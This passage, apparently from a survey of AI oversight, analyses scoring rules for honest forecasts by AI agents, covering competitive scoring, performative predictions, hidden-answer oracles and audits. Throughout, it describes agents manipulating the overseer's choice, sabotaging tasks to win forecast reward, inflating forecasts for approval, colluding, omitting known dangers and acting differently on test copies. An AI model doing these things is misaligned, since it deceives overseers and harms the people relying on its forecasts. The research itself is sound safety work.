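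Under the disagreement-seeking-max rule, the overseer takes an action on which the forecasts differ, if there is one, and otherwise the action with the best forecast. This gives an even stronger guarantee, because honesty about every action is then the only equilibrium. But if the agents disagree only about a disastrous plan, with one giving it a 2% chance of success and the other 3%, the overseer has to run it. Hudson acknowledges that small errors make this rule's choices arbitrary.

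Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can do this for every consistent set of preferences only if it gives each agent its score minus the others' average, possibly plus an amount that depends only on the other agents' forecasts. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the overseer doesn't have to specify in the reward which ones are good. Hudson concludes that incentives for honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to arise by accident. Oesterheld and Conitzer's rules for a single agent don't contradict the proof, because they require the overseer to grade the outcomes.

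### What stays inaccurate

Under optimistic-max, the forecasts for untaken actions can still be wrong, but a rival can exploit some of the errors. Plan A has a 50% chance of success, so an agent can get plan B chosen by claiming slightly more than 50% for it. If plan B's true chance is 45%, this claim lowers the agent's accuracy score by only about 0.0025. The agent therefore outscores its rival whenever the rival's forecast for plan B is off by more than 5 percentage points, so an equilibrium forecast has to lie between 40% and 50%. If plan B's true chance is 25%, the claim lowers the score by about 0.0625, and any forecast from 0% to 50% is possible in equilibrium. The logarithmic score would narrow that range to between about 8% and 50%.

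So the overseer gets good forecasts for close alternatives and poor ones for bad plans. It learns that a rejected plan is worse than the chosen one, but perhaps not whether it would merely fail or destroy the customer records.

An overseer willing to randomize its choice of action can learn more. Hudson shows that, under mild conditions on how the overseer's choice responds to the forecasts, the agents must be honest about every action that has some chance of being taken. The overseer can still give zero probability to any action that the forecasts show to be unacceptable. A single agent could use this to block a good plan by predicting disaster, but with two agents, the other would score better by correcting the prediction. But the incentive to be honest is weak for actions the overseer rarely chooses. If the overseer runs a plan 1% of the time, a lie of 30 percentage points about it lowers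 the liar's score by an average of 0.0009.

The list of actions also has to be detailed. If one option is just "migrate on Sunday", a forecast could still influence which commands the overseer approves on Sunday. Spelling out every variant might produce a thousand plans, but Hudson proves that the overseer can find the best one in about ten comparisons. The overseer splits the plans into two halves, asks what would happen if it went on to choose from each half in the same way, and keeps the better half. An even quicker method is to ask an agent which plan the overseer will choose, then compare that plan with all the others as a group.

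### Experiments in a toy environment

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated overseer with random preferences chose between the actions, more often taking those whose forecasts it preferred. Hudson trained the forecasting models on the logarithmic score and let training account for how changing a forecast would alter the overseer's choice, so that a model could learn to manipulate that choice.

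The first experiment compared ordinary scoring with two versions of joint scoring. In one version, a model's forecast was scored against an identical copy of itself. In the other, the model made two slightly different forecasts because dropout randomly switched off parts of the network each time.

Under ordinary scoring, the model became the most accurate about the actions the overseer took, because it steered the overseer toward predictable ones. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the overseer's results leveled off early. Under both versions of joint scoring, accuracy across all actions kept improving, and the overseer got better results. Hudson suggests that manipulation reinforces itself, because the worse the model forecasts an action, the more it gains by steering the overseer away from it, and the model then gets less practice at forecasting that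 action.

The second experiment started with a model that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson retrained it with each version of joint scoring, and with ordinary scoring that ignored the forecast's effect on the choice. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as ignoring the effect, since the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further than ignoring the effect, and led to better results for the overseer. Changing the scoring rule, averaging the forecasts, and using more than two agents made no major difference.

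These experiments support the basic mechanism, but not the whole theorem. The simulated overseer gave every action some chance of being chosen, while the theorem is attractive mainly because the overseer doesn't have to. In one check, Hudson limited the choice to the better half of the actions and found similar results. The competing forecasts also came from the same network, so neither forecaster knew anything important that the other didn't. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of predictions that affect outcomes, still lists zero-sum competition only as a potential solution.

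### Unequal information

The assumption that the agents know the same things matters most when one of them has discovered a danger. Suppose both agents give plan A a 60% chance of success. Agent 2 gives plan B 65%, but agent 1 has found a forgotten billing job and knows plan B will fail.

Under optimistic-max, agent 1 can honestly report 0% for plan B, but the overseer goes by agent 2's 65% and runs it. Agent 1 earns 0.4225 from its rival's mistake. Under mean-max, an honest report would lead the overseer to plan A, and both agents would earn zero. But agent 1 can report 0% for both plans. The averages are then 30% for plan A and 32.5% for plan B, so the overseer runs plan B and agent 1 earns 0.4225. Agent 1 isn't penalized for lying about plan A, because the overseer never runs that plan.

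Hudson replies that two copies of one model know roughly the same things, and that the slightly different forecasts in the dropout experiment didn't lead to dishonesty. But random noise in a network is a milder test than letting one agent read a file that the other hasn't. The overseer could give each agent a log of everything the other has read. It could also let the agents see each other's forecasts and revise their own, but an agent might then give a misleading first forecast so that its rival draws the wrong conclusion. Hudson leaves the theory of agents with different information to future work.

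### Copies, coalitions and prizes

Using copies makes the agents' information more equal, but copies also share mistakes. Training can still correct a shared mistake about an action the overseer takes, because each copy's reward rises as its own forecast improves, while the training procedure treats the other copy's forecast as fixed. A shared mistake about an action the overseer never takes can go uncorrected indefinitely.

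Collusion is harder to rule out. Two agents that care only about their rewards can't gain from it as a pair, because their rewards add up to zero. But they also lose no reward by telling the same lie, so if both want the migration to go ahead for some other reason, they can both say 95%. The theorem relies on each agent having an incentive to undercut the other, and an agent that expects its copy to reason exactly as it does may see no opportunity to do so. Treating the other copy's forecast as fixed during training favors honesty, but a capable model may not treat it as fixed later.

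Adding a third agent gives the other two an opportunity to collude. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, proved that under competitive scoring, any coalition that includes at least two agents but not all of them can gain by coordinating its reports when its members disagree. For example, two agents who believe that an event has a 20% and an 80% chance can both report 50%. Under Hudson's formula with three agents, this earns the pair 0.09 more in total than honest reports would, whatever happens, and the third agent loses the same amount. The overseer sees agreement between two agents who sharply disagree. Chun and Shachter think it unlikely that any strictly proper mechanism can prevent this.

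The overseer also has to base the reward on the difference between the two scores instead of giving a fixed prize for the better one. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate toward 0% or 100%. If both agents believe that an event has an 80% chance and one reports 80%, the other can report 81% and win four times out of five. Standard GRPO would have the same effect as a fixed prize when comparing two forecasts, because it divides the gap between their rewards by the rewards' standard deviation, which leaves only the gap's sign.

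Since the agents expect to earn nothing, an overseer may want to subsidize them, especially if they are people or companies. A fixed fee is harmless in a single decision, but payment for improving on a starting forecast is not. If the starting forecast is 50% for both migration plans, an honest forecast raises the expected Brier reward by 0.0625 for plan B but not at all for plan A, so both agents would prefer plan B. Even a fixed fee can distort the search through a thousand plans, because an agent paid for each comparison may prefer that the search take a different route. Hudson's proof for the search therefore sets the fee to zero.

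### When one forecaster carries out the action

Joint scoring removes the incentive to make the world more predictable for everyone, but an agent that can act gains by surprising its rival. Suppose the agent competes with an outside forecaster who gives the migration an 80% chance of success. If the agent does the job properly and also says 80%, it earns zero. If it says 0% and deletes a configuration file, it scores 1 against the outsider's 0.36 and earns 0.64. With the Brier reward alone, the same sabotage would have gained only 0.16.

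A task reward of 1 for success can prevent this, but the forecast reward has to carry less weight than before. If the acting agent reports $c$, the outsider reports $r$, and the difference between their Brier rewards has weight $w$, then success pays the acting agent

$$1+2w(c-r)$$

more than failure does. For this never to be negative, $w$ can be at most 0.5, half the limit for an agent that forecasts alone. At weight 1, an agent whose rival says 80% does better by failing on purpose whenever its real chance of success is below 60%. With more forecasters who can cause damage, the high cost that Shi and colleagues found remains a problem even when there are restrictions on what the forecasters can do.

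The task reward also gives the acting agent an incentive to get its action approved. If the overseer relies on the more favorable forecast, the agent can still raise its forecast to the approval cutoff even if the outsider is honest. For markets in which experts forecast in turn, Boutilier suggests starting with those who have the most to gain from the decision. The overseer could ask the acting agent first and then let the outsider revise the agent's forecast, but this would help only if the outsider could tell when the agent was exaggerating.

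It seems safer to have two agents without tools do the forecasting and to reward the acting agent only for the task. Each forecaster then expects a reward of zero whether the overseer approves the migration or blocks it, so the overseer doesn't need to reward them for blocked proposals. The forecasters could be copies of the acting agent that read its plan and full log but can't run commands. They wouldn't know about anything the acting agent had noticed but left out, such as the billing job, and the acting agent would have a reason to leave it out if a warning might lose it the task reward.

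## Forecasts that change the outcome they describe

A forecaster with no tools and no stake in which action the overseer takes can still change what happens, because people read its forecast. Suppose the overseer has already approved the database migration and sends the forecast to the staff. If they read that the migration will probably fail, they may keep the old database running and switch back at the first warning, which makes failure more likely. They may instead spend the week fixing weak points, which makes failure less likely.

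Researchers call a forecast performative if it affects the outcome it describes. Let $f(c)$ be the true chance of success after readers see a forecast of $c$. The forecast is a fixed point if $f(c)=c$, meaning that it is accurate even after they react to it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) counts a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, because readers can still rely on it after reacting to it.

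A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people act on it, and self-defeating if it turns out wrong because they do. A forecast that the sun will rise is a fixed point, meaning it stays correct after people react to it, but it isn't self-fulfilling because their reactions don't affect the sunrise. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also counts a forecast as self-fulfilling if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about. For example, if staff abandon a migration because they were told it would fail, and it would have failed anyway, the forecast hasn't changed the result, but the staff can't tell from the result whether the forecast was right.

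### Whether an accurate forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because a forecast influences the events it describes. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts two replies from 1954, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and by Herbert Simon, who studied elections. They argued that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that equals the outcome it causes. For a yes-or-no event, if a small change in the forecast $c$ never makes the true chance $f(c)$ jump, the graph of $f$ is an unbroken curve. It starts at or above 0 and ends at or below 1, so it must meet the diagonal line somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the true chance, $f(c)=c$.

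The argument fails if people react abruptly. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. Distancing always keeps cases low, and cases are always high without it. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no forecast is correct.

A scoring rule still gives some wrong forecasts a higher expected score than others. Suppose the migration has a 60% chance of success, but if the staff read a forecast below 70%, they will work through the weekend and raise the chance to 95%. Among forecasts in whole percentages, 69% has the highest expected Brier reward, about 0.885, because it is the closest to 95% that still prompts the staff to do the extra work. The migration will then probably succeed, but the forecast is 26 percentage points below the actual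 chance of success.

There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and after a forecast of $c$ the true chance of a run is

$$f(c)=c-1.5\,(c-0.1)(c-0.6)(c-0.9).$$

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is accurate once the newspaper has published it. But the 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 65% instead, the true chance becomes about 66%, and if the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match, the forecast will drift up to 90%.

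### Accuracy and predictability

Now suppose the staff prepare more thoroughly when they think success is more likely. The migration has a 30% chance of success if they read a forecast of 0%, and an 80% chance if they read a forecast of 100%. The chance rises linearly in between, so $f(c)=0.3+0.5c$. The only fixed point is 0.6, and an honest forecaster expects a Brier reward of $1-0.6\times0.4=0.76$.

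For any report, the expected reward is

$$E[R]=1-f(c)+2c\,f(c)-c^2=0.7+0.1c.$$

The squared terms cancel, and the reward rises until the report reaches 1, so the forecaster does best by reporting that success is certain. This gives a reward of 0.80, although the migration then succeeds only 80% of the time.

With weaker influence, $f(c)=0.42+0.3c$, the fixed point is still 0.6. The expected reward is now $0.58+0.54c-0.4c^2$, which is highest at a report of 0.675.

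| Report | True chance, stronger influence | Expected reward | True chance, weaker influence | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.7675 | 0.6225 | 0.76225 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.756 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Two forces act on the report, one from each part of the expected Brier reward, in which $f(c)$ now takes the place of a fixed true chance:

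$$E[R]=\big[1-f(c)\,(1-f(c))\big]-(c-f(c))^2.$$

The penalty for inaccuracy encourages the forecaster to report a probability close to the true chance, while the term in square brackets rewards it for moving the true chance toward 0 or 1. The agent that deleted a configuration file exploited the same term, but here a forecaster can exploit it through its forecast alone.

Near the fixed point, a small lie costs almost nothing. In the weaker case, raising the report from 60% to 61% makes the forecast wrong by 0.7 percentage points, which costs about 0.00005. It also raises the true chance by 0.3 points, which is worth about 0.0006. The two forces balance when

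$$c-f(c)=f'(c)\left(c-\tfrac12\right),$$

so the error in the best report is the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 50%. At 0.675, this is $0.3\times0.175=0.0525$.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this kind of influence drift, because the true chance moves toward the forecast. Under drift, forecasters overstate chances above 50% and understate chances below it. Chan also models reversion, in which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. For example, a candidate's supporters may stay home if they read that victory is nearly assured. Suppose a candidate would have an 80% chance of winning without a published forecast. In Chan's model the fixed point is then about 73%, but a forecaster earning the Brier reward does best by understating the candidate's chances to keep the election predictable. The best forecast to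 publish is 68%, after which the true chance is 76%.

Chan then adds audits, which are more likely to catch a misreport the further it is from the truth. The audits reduce the distortion but don't remove it, because the expected fine for a very small lie is also close to zero. In the weaker migration case, an expected fine equal to the squared distance from 0.6 lowers the best report from 67.5% to about 62%.

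### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids the problem altogether. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between 0 and 1, people could react in a way that makes this forecast the only fixed point, yet gives some other report a higher expected score. If every forecast came exactly true, a more extreme forecast in at least one direction would score higher, because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the forecast probability. If the forecast's influence were very slightly weaker, so that only one fixed point remained, the extreme forecast would be slightly wrong and score a little lower, but still higher than the fixed point.

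If the forecast's influence on the outcome is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, the best report is almost never a fixed point, unless it is 0 or 1. A fixed point between those values can be the best report only if the influence is zero there or the curve of honest rewards is flat there, as the Brier curve is at 50%.

The error has a limit that depends on $L$, the steepest slope of $f$, which measures how strongly the forecast can influence the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, the best report differs from the true chance by at most $L/2$ under the Brier reward and about $0.22L$ under the logarithmic score. If $L$ is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best report's distance from it is at most these limits divided by $1-L$. At $L=0.3$, the best report under the Brier reward is at most 15 percentage points from the true chance and about 21 from the fixed point.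 Under the logarithmic score, these limits are about 7 and 10 points.

The logarithmic score does not help much in the weaker migration case, where its best report is about 67%, almost the same as under the Brier reward. In the stronger case, its best report is about 82% instead of 100%, and the true chance given that report is 71%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using Brier's rule and randomly generated linear influences. Across 948 cases, the straight-line distance between the best report's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. An error of this size could mean, for example, overstating one outcome's probability by 7 percentage points and understating another's by 7. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was far from giving every outcome the same probability, and that distance mattered somewhat more than the strength of the influence.

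Training might not find the best-scoring report if its score is only slightly better than an honest one's. In the weaker migration case the advantage is 0.00225, and the difference would take about 30,000 migrations with each report to reach two standard errors. In the stronger case the advantage is 0.04, and about 420 migrations with each report would be enough. Which report training finds also depends on the method, because policy-gradient methods such as GRPO push toward the best-scoring report, whereas some other methods settle at fixed points.

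### Two outcomes and three

For a yes-or-no event, an overseer who knows a limit on the influence can choose a rule that makes the best report as accurate as desired. The error depends on how steep the curve of honest rewards, $G$, is compared with how sharply it bends. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, such as

$$G(c)=\frac{e^{Kc}}{K},$$

which bends sharply compared with its slope at every point. The error is then at most $L/K$. With $K=50$, the best report in the stronger migration case falls from 100% to 62%, and the true chance is 61%.

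The drawback is that with $K=50$, the penalty for a small error is about 4,000 times as large when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. A model trained on this rule might learn very little about forecasting events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has this drawback. As the permitted error shrinks, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for the same misreport grows exponentially, even among forecasts between 25% and 75%.

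With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, because a forecaster can lie about the chance of one outcome to make another more predictable. Suppose the migration can succeed, cause an outage, or destroy customer records, and the honest forecast is 60%, 20% and 20%. The staff take more care if they read that a failure would probably destroy the records. Each 10 percentage points that the forecast moves from an outage to lost records raises the actual chance of success by 5 points and lowers the chance of each kind of failure by 2.5.

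Under Brier's rule for several outcomes, the agent's best report is about 66% for success, 5% for an outage and 29% for lost records. The true chances are then about 66%, 17% and 17%. The agent is accurate about success but exaggerates the risk to the records, because a higher stated risk makes the staff more careful, which makes success more likely.

A different rule could deter this lie, but no rule can deter every lie of this kind. With two possible outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line, and the overseer can make the reward curve bend sharply everywhere along it. With three outcomes, the forecasts form a triangle. The triangle contains curves along which every honest forecast earns the same expected reward, like contour lines on a map. The penalty for a lie along one of these contours depends on how sharply the contour bends, and a contour that encloses a large part of the triangle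 can't bend sharply everywhere.

In their proof, Oesterheld and colleagues find a nearly straight stretch of the contour, where a dishonest forecast along it lowers the expected score only slightly. They then construct an influence under which this forecast moves the true probabilities across the contour, toward forecasts that score higher. Making the rule steeper doesn't help, because it increases both the gain and the penalty.

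The unavoidable error that the proof establishes is small, about 1.3% of $L$ when the influence is weak, so the theorem does not rule out forecasts accurate enough to be useful. But an overseer who asks for several consequence forecasts at once will probably face the same difficulty even if each is a yes-or-no question, because a lie about one effect can change the chance of another.

### Which accurate forecast pays most

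When several forecasts would be accurate, the expected score of each is the value of $G$ at that probability. Since $G$ is convex, the best-scoring accurate forecast of a yes-or-no event is always the lowest or the highest one. The Brier curve is symmetric, so whichever of these is further from 50% scores better. In the bank example, the accurate forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% score 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91. If the newspaper's system could publish only accurate forecasts, it would score as well by making a bank run likely as by making it unlikely.

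If the system can also publish inaccurate forecasts, its best report is that a bank run is certain. This raises the true chance of a run to 94.6% and scores 0.946. The best report at the low end is about 3%, which scores 0.922. The scores differ because readers happen to react more strongly to forecasts around 90% than to those around 10%. Under the logarithmic score, the best report also predicts a run, at about 97%.

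The overseer could favor the calmer outcome by adding a task reward of 1 if no run occurs. The accurate forecast of 10% would then earn 1.81 and the accurate forecast of 90% only 1.01. The system would earn the most by reporting about 2%, and the true chance of a run would then be about 8%. An 8% chance of a run is far better for the bank's customers, but the forecast understates the risk. The overseer also has to decide in advance which outcome is good.

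Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to letting a forecaster choose among accurate answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Because her investors will also read the answer, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each prove accurate. The question gives no reason to prefer one, so a forecaster that picks one is making a decision about her company. Heitzig proposes that it instead report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

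An accurate forecast can also harm the people it describes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical center that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those who a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, and the center stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients it would help.

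Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumors, and radiotherapy raises their chance of surviving six months from 30% to 50%. The other patients have a 70% chance with or without it. When the center treated everyone, the model had an AUROC of 0.60 for telling survivors from those who died. Under the new policy, its AUROC rises to 0.70 because more patients with fast-growing tumors die.

If the center retrains the model on the new records, the model will forecast a 30% chance of survival for these patients, which is accurate as long as they go untreated. Suppose the center then treats anyone with a forecast above 40%. A forecast of 50% would now be accurate too, because the patients would receive radiotherapy. The Brier reward is 0.79 for the 30% forecast and 0.75 for the 50% forecast, so a model trained to maximize this reward would favor the forecast that leaves the patients untreated.

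In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) similarly proves that a forecaster can always predict social events in general accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence them, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Perdomo counts forecasts as accurate if statistical tests cannot distinguish real outcomes from ones simulated using the forecasts. This standard, called outcome indistinguishability, does not require an exact fixed point for each event.

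A forecast may turn out wrong because it was useful. If an agent warns that a migration will probably fail and staff fix the fault, the migration succeeds and the warning scores badly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a medical model is well calibrated on past records and remains so after doctors start using it, it is useless for treatment decisions, because using it has not changed patients' outcomes. An overseer who judged an agent only by its calibration would penalize it for warnings that prevented failures.

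## Keeping a forecast's influence out of its reward

One way to avoid penalizing a useful warning is to score it only when nobody could act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed this in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Later researchers tried to remove a forecast's influence from its reward while still letting people read the forecast.

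### Scoring only unread forecasts

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, an automated system hides a small, random share of the oracle's answers from everyone. It waits for the outcome and then rewards the oracle with a proper scoring rule. For every other answer, the reward is zero, and the operators shut the oracle down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(c,Y),$$

where $S$ is the scoring rule and $I_E$ is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no readers, and in those cases the answer can't affect the outcome. Its best forecast is therefore the chance of the event if nobody reads the forecast.

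Suppose a migration has a 30% chance of success if the staff hear nothing and a 90% chance if a warning leads them to fix a fault. The oracle does best by forecasting 30%. If the staff read the forecast and fix the fault, the migration will probably succeed, but this doesn't lower the oracle's score.

The forecast describes what would happen if its readers never saw it, and they have to remember that when they use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. For this company, only a prediction of 10.5 would have stayed accurate after publication,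 and training did not reward the network for finding it.

The design assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the system that records outcomes. The overseer also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. The first oracle might anticipate this and predict what will happen once people have read the second answer.

An overseer who wants to use forecasts to approve or block migrations has to run some migrations without reading their forecasts, because it can't base its decision on a forecast it hasn't read, and blocked migrations have no outcomes to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about medicine, where asking whether a treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden.

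Suppose the overseer approves 2% of proposed migrations, chosen at random, without seeing their forecasts. If one proposal in ten would destroy customer records, and the overseer would have blocked all of these after seeing the forecasts, blind approval destroys records about once in every 500 proposals. The forecaster also learns from only 2% of proposals. The overseer doesn't need to weight the scores, though, because the chance of hiding a forecast doesn't depend on its content.

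*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the system chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, although people can read every answer. This avoids blind approvals, but the forecasts then depend on the system's model of what would happen without readers, and there are no hidden forecasts to check that model against.

None of this works if the forecaster also carries out the migration. An agent knows its own forecast even when it is hidden from everyone else, so it can forecast failure and then cause it by deleting a configuration file. A task reward also gives the agent a reason to inflate its forecast. If it claims 70% instead of 60% to win approval, it loses 0.01 in expected Brier reward, but only in the 2% of cases where the forecast is hidden, so the average loss is 0.0002. In the other 98%, the lie wins approval and a 60% chance of the task reward,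 which is worth 0.588 when averaged over all cases.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. A forecast in whole percentages has only 101 possible values, which leaves little room for a persuasive argument or a hidden message. But a single number can still influence the outcome, as when a newspaper's forecast causes a bank run. They consider questions whose answers can influence the outcome this way the worst ones to ask this kind of oracle.

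### Forecasts for each possible response

An overseer can instead publish the forecast and ask what will happen under each possible response to it. In Boeken and colleagues' epidemic example, no single forecast is correct, because any forecast above 50% leads to social distancing, which prevents the epidemic, and without distancing the epidemic is certain. But a conditional forecast of 100% without distancing and 0% with it is correct whatever the policymakers do.

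*Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives a less extreme version, in which the chance of the event is 80% without an intervention and 25% with one. The same approach applies to the staff who work through the weekend only if they read a forecast below 70%. The forecaster can correctly say 60% without the extra work and 95% with it.

Boeken and colleagues use a diagram with arrows from causes to effects to prove when this is guaranteed to work. If every route from the forecast to the outcome runs through the recorded response, and nothing else influences both the response and the outcome, the chance of the outcome under each response doesn't depend on the forecast. Those chances are then the only correct conditional forecast. If some route bypasses the response, people could react in a way that fits the diagram but leaves no forecast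 correct.

"The staff worked over the weekend" may describe the response too coarsely. People who read a forecast of 20% might check more carefully than people who read 65%, even if they work the same hours. When an agent forecasts its own action, the relevant response includes everything the agent does afterward. The forecast would have to be conditional on the agent's exact commands, because an agent told to "run the migration" could still add a command that makes the migration fail.

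Shorter forecasts avoid some of these problems. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland whose forecasts covered such short periods that new public health measures would hardly affect them. An overseer could ask the agent to forecast only the first few minutes after a migration, but this would miss damage that takes a week to appear.

Even if a correct conditional forecast exists, an ordinary scoring rule may reward an incorrect one more. In another of Boeken's examples, an event has a 50% chance without an intervention and a 25% chance with one. If the forecaster reports these chances correctly, nobody intervenes and its expected Brier reward is 0.75. If it reports 40% for both, people intervene and its expected reward is 0.79. People might respond this way if the event is a success and they intervene only when the forecast gives intervening at least a 40%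 chance of success. The forecaster then gains by overstating the chance of success under the response people choose. In the earlier example with two migration plans, it only had to lie about the plan that the overseer rejected.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a scoring rule of the usual kind can't prevent this for every possible reaction if it can score a slightly wrong forecast of one event higher than a correct forecast of another. The Brier reward meets this condition, since the wrong forecast in the example scores 0.79 and the correct forecast of the harder event scores 0.75. An overseer can avoid the problem when it controls the response, for example by randomizing the response and weighting the scores, but it usually can't control how the staff or the public react.

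### Paying for accuracy alone

A forecaster that can influence the outcome can raise its expected Brier reward by making the outcome more predictable, which shrinks the reward's $p(1-p)$ term. Boeken and colleagues propose removing that term and penalizing only the squared gap between the forecast and the true chance $p$, which they call the performative divergence. The table compares the two rewards for the migration whose chance of success is $0.3+0.5c$ after a forecast of $c$.

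| Forecast | True chance | Expected Brier reward | Minus the squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.76 | 0 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.78 | −0.01 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.80 | −0.04 |

The accurate forecast now scores highest. The method also works for three or more outcomes, where no ordinary scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. It requires only that a correct forecast exists, so the recorded response doesn't have to account for all of the forecast's influence.

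The overseer doesn't know the true chance, but it can estimate the squared gap from several outcomes. Suppose it observes $n$ outcomes of the same action after the same forecast, and a share $\hat p$ of them are successes. The quantity $(\hat p-c)^2$ is too large on average, because $\hat p$ varies around the true chance by luck. Boeken and colleagues correct for this with

$$(\hat p-c)^2-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1},$$

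which on average equals the true squared gap.

With only one outcome, the formula divides by zero, and no other formula can replace it. The average of any payment that depends on one yes-or-no outcome is a straight line in $p$, while the squared gap is a curve. With two outcomes, the formula simplifies to the product of the two errors:

$$(c-Y_1)(c-Y_2).$$

After a forecast of 80%, the penalty is 0.04 if both migrations succeed, 0.64 if both fail, and −0.16, a bonus, if only one succeeds. The penalty averages zero when the true chance of success is 80%, and 0.04, the square of the 20-point error, when it is 60%.

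This largely solves the problem of choosing between actions. An agent that deletes a configuration file and correctly forecasts failure has an average penalty of zero, and so does an agent that runs the migration and forecasts it honestly. Even a tiny task reward then favors the better action, however much weight the overseer puts on the forecast. But the score alone doesn't favor the better action. In the bank example, the accurate forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all earn the same score, so the newspaper's system has no reason to cause a run or to prevent one. A forecaster also loses nothing by steering the overseer to the worse of two plans, as long as its forecast for the chosen plan is accurate.

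Two comparable outcomes may be hard to find, since a company with one customer database migrates it only once. The overseer could ask for one forecast that covers a group of similar servers, or run the migration on several copies of the database. A noisy estimate doesn't weaken the incentive on average. The overseer also doesn't need to know how likely each response was, which inverse probability weighting would require.

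The outcomes must also be independent. If a shared bug makes two migrations always succeed or fail together, the average penalty becomes $(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$, and the forecaster can again gain by making the outcome predictable.

An agent that carries out both migrations can exploit this assumption. If it forecasts 50% and makes sure that exactly one migration succeeds, its penalty is −0.25, which is better than the average of zero for an honest agent. It may also gain by ruining a migration that would have succeeded. If it forecasts 20%, the forecast penalty has weight 2, and the average task reward is at most 1, then completing both migrations gives a total reward of $1-1.28=-0.28$, while ruining one gives $0.5+0.32=0.82$. To ensure that ruining a migration never increases the agent's total reward, the overseer has to keep the weight at 0.5 or below, which is half the limit for the Brier reward.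 The method therefore removes the weight limit for choosing an action but requires a stricter one for what the agent does after the forecast.

### Audits

A company can also investigate how a forecaster arrived at its forecast. Chan has in mind something like subpoenaing a financial institution's documents after it misreports an economic figure. In Chan's model, larger misreports are fined more often.

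When the forecaster also earns a strictly proper score, a small enough lie still raises its expected reward despite the fines, unless the true chance is 0%, 50% or 100%. Chan derives the size of the lie that maximizes expected reward under the Brier reward. In the migration with the stronger influence, an expected fine equal to the squared distance between the report and 60% lowers the best report from 100% to 65%. A fine ten times as large lowers it to 60.5%.

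Chan's alternative is to pay the forecaster a fixed salary and rely on audits alone. The salary doesn't depend on the forecast, so the forecaster does best by minimizing the expected fine, which is zero only for an honest report. A fixed payment of 1, minus the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance, is the Brier reward without its predictability term, so Boeken and colleagues' estimator could be seen as a way to audit forecasts using their outcomes.

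Chan acknowledges that the model assumes an auditor can judge how far a forecast is from the true chance. If the auditor could always do that, the overseer wouldn't need the forecast. The auditor must also decide which chance counts as true. In Chan's election example, a candidate has an 80% chance of winning if nobody publishes a forecast, but only about 69% after a published forecast of 80%. Chan's audits would reward the forecaster for saying 80%, which is accurate only if the forecast isn't published.

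Chan is also unsure how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. An auditor could check an agent's log for evidence that its forecast ignored, such as a forgotten billing job that the agent had read about before forecasting a 95% chance of success. Alternatively, the auditor could pick one forecast in twenty, run that migration fifty times on copies of the system, and compare the forecast with the results. But the agent might behave differently on the copies if it could tell them apart from the real system.

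### Training on past outcomes

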